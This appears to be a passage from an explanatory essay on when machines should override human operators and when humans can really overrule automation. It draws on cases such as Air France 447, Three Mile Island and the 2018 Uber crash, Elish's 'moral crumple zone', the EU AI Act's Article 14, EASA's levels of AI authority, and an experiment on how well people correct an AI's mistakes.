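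Nuclear plants apply the same reasoning to their emergency diesel generators. In an accident, an American plant's generators keep running through most of the faults that would normally shut them down, though overspeed still stops them. Designers can set this priority in advance because a ruined generator is always a much smaller loss than a reactor without cooling. On a ship, whether the engine is worth sacrificing depends on where the ship is, so the designer can't decide beforehand.

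### When a machine can safely insist

Whether these restrictions work depends mostly on whether the state the machine imposes is safe, how long the operator has to object, and who can grant an exception.

| Intervention | When the imposed state is unsafe | Time to seek an exception | Who can grant it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug block | The patient urgently needs both drugs | Usually hours | Pharmacist |
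| Emergency braking | Another vehicle is close behind | About a second | Driver |
| Train protection | The train is on fire in a tunnel | Minutes, once stopped | Signaller |
| Reactor cooling | Rarely, in the early stages | Often many minutes | Operators, if set conditions are met |
| Engine shutdown | The ship is near rocks or a bridge | Seconds to minutes | Officer on the bridge |

Train protection meets all three conditions best. A stopped train is nearly always safe, and the signaller has information the driver lacks and doesn't share the driver's wish to save time. At Wootton Bassett, the crew got around this arrangement by granting themselves the exception, and nobody outside the cab knew. The drug block also required a second person, but the patient's condition could worsen while the clinician sought approval. A hospital can reduce that risk by giving a few doses while a pharmacist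 reviews the order, but a railway can't similarly let a train go slightly past a red signal.

Emergency braking leaves no time to consult anyone, so the driver has to keep the override. A ship's officer has to keep it for an automatic engine shutdown close to rocks for the same reason, and also because the officer has information that the machine lacks. In both cases designers have to accept that operators will sometimes use the override wrongly.

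A terrain warning has features of both groups. Climbing is usually safe, which favours making the crew obey, but there is no time to ask a controller for permission to ignore the warning. Aviation authorities therefore grant that permission in advance, for daylight and clear conditions. The rule for emergency pumps after Three Mile Island is similar, except that a reactor operator can check the required readings on a panel, while a pilot has to see at a glance that there is no danger.

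## Responsibility, law and whether an override can be used in practice

A pilot legally keeps final authority over the aircraft during a terrain warning at night, even though there is no time to consult anyone and the airline has already told the crew what to do. European lawmakers now rely on the same kind of authority for artificial intelligence (AI) by requiring human supervisors who can overrule it, but this protects people only if the supervisors can use that power in practice.

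### When an operator can really refuse

An operator can use an override if they notice that the automation is wrong, understand the problem well enough to do something better, have time to do it, and do not face a penalty so heavy that refusing to follow the automation is unthinkable. Inagaki and Sheridan describe a similar sequence, using Mica Endsley's three levels of situation awareness: perceiving the important facts, understanding what they mean, and foreseeing what will happen next. A person can miss a fact because they are distracted, or misunderstand it because of a false assumption. They add that a person with perfect awareness can still run out of time.

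*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes six known accidents in the 1980s in which the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses. If a technician typed a certain sequence of commands quickly, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error indicating that it had not, so the technician gave the dose again. Technicians could stop treatment at any time, but their only sign of trouble was that some patients complained of pain.

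On Air France flight 447, the crew knew at once that something was wrong but did not understand it. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, which disconnected the autopilot and removed the stall protection, and one pilot pulled the nose up until the wing stalled. The angle of attack eventually reached 41 degrees, so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the spoken stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning resumed. The two sidesticks did not move together, so neither pilot could feel the other making the opposite input. The crew had more than four minutes and full control of the aircraft, but all 228 people on board died.

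Understanding a problem does not help operators if it comes too late. In Inagaki's take-off experiment, a display correctly showed participants whether to stop or go, but some who had full authority still ran off the runway. The second 737 MAX crew found the right switches only after the automation had pushed the trim too far for them to correct by hand.

The effect of a penalty depends on how it compares with the penalty for going along with the machine. Suppose an operator thinks there is a probability p that the automation is wrong. Let R be what the operator personally suffers for refusing advice that turns out to be right, and F what they suffer for following advice that turns out to be wrong. An operator who cares only about these penalties refuses when

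p > R / (R + F)

If the penalty for wrongly refusing the machine's advice (R) is 20 times the penalty for wrongly following it (F), the operator has to be more than 95% sure that the machine is wrong before refusing. If an employer disciplines people for departing from the advice but never for following it, F is zero and the operator never refuses, even if the manual allows it.

A heavy penalty is sometimes justified. The duty to obey "Pull up" is meant to make R large for a crew in cloud, because the crew has no good way to check the warning. But a crew at cruising height that has just flown through false satellite signals can notice, understand and correct a false warning, so the same penalty discourages a sound decision. Such a penalty is also hard to defend in a hospital or benefits office, where wrongly following the computer may do as much harm as wrongly refusing it.

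### The moral crumple zone

People may still blame an operator who could not use the override. Elish, a researcher at the Data & Society institute, calls this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's main examples are Air France 447 and Three Mile Island. Within two weeks of the reactor accident, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming it mainly on human error. The presidential commission also stressed "human failures", although it criticised the design of the control room too. Readers of the headlines would have learned little about how managers had kept the plant running for weeks with a purification system that repeatedly clogged, or how workers had followed instructions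 to test valves in a way that cut corners to save money.

Certification can have the same effect. Elish points out that an autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can be said to have failed. Manufacturers and regulators thus treat automation as safer than people until something goes wrong, and then expect people to outperform it.

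In a more recent case, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The car's software failed to recognise the woman, who was walking a bicycle across the road, and Uber's system had disabled the carmaker's automatic braking. Days later, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Prosecutors decided against charging the company. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

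The driver bore some blame, since the NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had assigned her alone to a whole shift of the kind of uneventful monitoring that Bainbridge had warned people do badly. The operators at Three Mile Island also turned off the cooling that would have saved the reactor. Elish accepts that such actions contributed to the accidents but objects to treating them as the whole explanation. She offers no way to measure how much blame would be fair.

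Elish's evidence is a few well-known accidents and mostly American news coverage, so it can't show how often moral crumple zones occur. She also gives the Therac-25 accidents as a counterexample. By the time they became widely known, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced them to the software, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. She therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has examined the design. A good investigation can correct the record, but the operator may already have lost a job or faced a prosecutor.

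### Why some people want a name on every decision

Critics of automation that has no responsible human worry more that nobody will answer for what it does. So many programmers, managers and suppliers contribute to a system that each can blame another. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whom Elish cites, called this the problem of many hands. A person who will have to answer for an accident has good reason to report faults, insist on training and refuse equipment that doesn't work. If nobody is willing to accept that responsibility, the employer and the supplier have to improve the system.

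*Reliability or ethics* (Söffker and Shyshova, 2025) lists further reasons why people want a human to make the final decision. The usual view is that only humans can weigh the moral consequences of an action or be held responsible for it. The laws of war assign responsibility for military decisions to people. Many people also find it reassuring to keep control over matters of life and death.

Wanting somebody to hold responsible is a poor reason for putting an operator in charge of a system that the operator can't control. Doing so comes close to making the operator a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for failures they had little control over. Naming a responsible person makes others careful only if that person can change whatever is likely to cause the accident. European airlines, for example, have to appoint an accountable manager with the authority to pay for whatever safety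 requires. A safety driver in a test car, however, can't restore brakes that the company has disabled, and if the driver takes all the blame, the company has less reason to restore them. The need for accountability is therefore a good reason to name somebody, but usually somebody who has a budget or controls the design.

Söffker and Shyshova, engineers at the University of Duisburg-Essen, help identify who that might be. They point out that people choose an AI system's decision criteria, select its training data and tune it, so humans greatly influence its decisions even when no human makes the final one. Those people had months to consider their choices.

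Inagaki and Sheridan write that when extremely short time hindered a person's decision, it "may not be wise" to blame that person merely because they had been given all the authority. Billings had argued that people who are responsible must have authority. Inagaki and Sheridan deny that people who have authority must therefore be responsible, since a designer can assign someone authority on paper without giving them time to use it. They argue that the machine should be allowed to act in such cases. Their argument is a reason not to blame the operator, but it doesn't settle who is responsible instead. If a company chooses to rely on a person responding within two seconds, it seems fair to hold the company responsible when the response doesn't come.

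### What the EU requires of AI systems

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act turns the idea of a human supervisor into a legal requirement. It covers "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure, as well as safety components of certain products. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The supervisors must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do the following:

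- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

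Article 14 deals directly with noticing and understanding errors. It does not specify how much time a supervisor must have, although a supervisor without enough time can hardly oversee a system "effectively". It also does not prevent employers from penalising people who overrule the computer. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, but this helps only if they can use that authority in practice.

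The stop button also requires a safe state for the system to stop in. A hiring program can stop at any time, but a system flying an aircraft has to hand control to a pilot or another system that can keep flying it.

These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk uses on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

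Article 14 will not apply directly to airliners, because the Act leaves the details for aircraft, cars, trains and ships' equipment to each industry's own rules. It requires only that those who write the aviation rules take Article 14 and the other high-risk requirements "into account". Today's terrain warnings are also outside the Act because it does not cover software that only follows rules written by people.

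### Aviation's levels of AI authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which is drafting the aviation rules, classifies AI into four levels by how much authority it has. EASA (2026) summarised these levels for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators in September. Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* explains that the highest level is split by whether a human can override the system.

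| Level | What the AI does | What the human can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Has nothing to override |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information or decide | Makes the decision |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Can intervene in every decision |
| 3A | Acts with a human supervising, but not involved in each decision | Can override when safety or security requires it |
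| 3B | Acts with no human involved | Cannot override |

In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI. The trade publication Unmanned Airspace reported that they cover Levels 1 and 2 and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the second proposal is meant to connect the general requirements to existing aviation regulations.

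EASA's guidance has gone further than its proposed rules. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its concept paper on AI, which adds Level 3 and considers operations in which the human is remote or absent. Consultation on the draft closed on 12 August.

These levels, like Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, describe the power a human formally has, not whether the human has time to use it. Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, but a learning system that worked the same way would apparently belong at Level 3A because the pilot could override it, though the pilot would have about a second to do so. An AI that diverted an airliner to another airport might also be at Level 3A and give the crew half an hour to override it.

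Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, distinguish two human roles by how much time a decision allows. A human "in the loop" approves each action, which suits slow decisions such as planning a route. A human "on the loop" only supervises, which suits actions that come too fast for a person to approve. But a person who is too slow to approve an action may also be too slow to veto it. Designers therefore tend to choose supervision in the situations where an override is hardest to use.

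EASA's conference paper states that placing a human in the loop "is not enough", and suggests that regulators ask applicants whether the human's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. It also suggests asking who remains responsible under advanced automation, but does not answer the question. Guillaume Soudain, an EASA software expert, told Aviation Week that people must fully oversee the design phase at every level. At Level 3B, the design phase is the only stage at which people have control. Operators have no override at that level, so they cannot be blamed for failing to use one.

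### Whether supervisors catch the machine's mistakes

A legal power to overrule an AI is useful only if people use it mostly when the AI is wrong. In her analysis of Article 14, summarised in HumanXAI (2026), Melanie Fink argues that automation bias and limited human attention make oversight much less effective than the law assumes.

Söffker and Shyshova report an experiment that tested this by asking people to recognise objects in pictures of road traffic within a few seconds. In one arrangement, an AI trained on 15,000 traffic images marked the objects first and a person checked its answers. In the other, the person answered first, then saw the AI's analysis and could reconsider if the two disagreed. Each arrangement produced 3,390 results.

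| Final result | AI answered first | Human answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Human and AI agreed, correctly | 2,213 | 1,666 |
| Human and AI agreed, wrongly | 295 | 314 |
| Corrected by the human, rightly | 496 | 468 |
| Corrected by the human, wrongly | 386 | 199 |
| Corrected by the AI, rightly | – | 169 |
| Corrected by the AI, wrongly | – | 574 |

When the AI answered first, people changed its answer 882 times and were right in 56% of those cases. If every wrong change replaced a correct answer, the AI had originally made 791 mistakes, and people corrected 63% of them but also overturned 15% of its correct answers. The share of wrong answers fell from 23% to 20%, a small improvement for so many interventions.

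The results were worse when the person answered first, with 32% of final answers wrong. In the cases recorded as corrected by the AI, 77% of final answers were wrong. People apparently abandoned many correct answers after seeing the AI's second opinion, so forming their own judgement first did not protect them from the AI's errors.

With the AI first, the error rate fell from 22% with a six-second limit to 18% with a ten-second limit. People working alone were wrong 15% of the time with six or eight seconds and 38% of the time with ten. Söffker and Shyshova suggest that too much time can lead to more errors, but a jump that large could also come from something peculiar to that part of the experiment.

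They conclude that the AI alone was best, with an error rate of 11%. That figure comes from a standard score for detecting objects in images, which doesn't measure the share of wrong answers in the experiment, so it is weak evidence that removing the human would have halved the errors. The counts above suggest that the human helped slightly.

Whether a supervisor helps depends on how good the AI already is. Let e be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, r the share of those that the supervisor corrects, and s the share of right answers that the supervisor spoils. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, supervision helps when

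e × r > (1 − e) × s

The earlier break-even condition for alerts also applies to advice. With r at 63% and s at 15%, the AI must be wrong more than 19% of the time for supervision to help. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time, the same supervisor would raise the error rate to about 16%. People would probably overrule a better AI less often, but they might also miss more of its remaining mistakes. A supervisor who helped when a system was introduced could therefore add errors as the system improved, unless somebody kept measuring r and s.

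The rule that two people must confirm a biometric identification looks better by this reasoning. If the two were as accurate as the people in the experiment and made their mistakes independently, only 14% of wrong identifications would get past both. The rule would also reject 28% of correct ones, but missing a match is often less harmful than arresting the wrong person. In practice, two people looking at the same blurred photograph will often make the same mistake, so the share of wrong identifications that get past both would probably be higher than 14%.

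These were first results from one experiment, and its task, which used traffic pictures and had no consequences, was very different from work in a cockpit or a police station. The results agree with a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, which Söffker and Shyshova cite. It found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. This evidence supports giving people the power to overrule an AI that makes frequent mistakes they can recognise, but it gives little support for requiring that power as the safeguard without testing how the particular supervisors use it.

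Safety-critical aircraft systems need far more reliability than a supervisor of this kind could provide. Hobbs and Li note that civil avionics must keep catastrophic faults down to about one in a billion. A supervisor who catches 63% of an AI's mistakes reduces them less than threefold, even if they never change a right answer to a wrong one. Hobbs and Li think the likeliest way to certify such an AI in the near term is to have a simpler program that engineers fully understand filter its commands, as Auto GCAS filters a pilot's. This works for dangers that engineers can define in advance, such as flying into the ground. It would not catch a wrong diagnosis or an unfair hiring decision, which engineers can't define in this way, but the people checking those decisions can at least have more than ten seconds.
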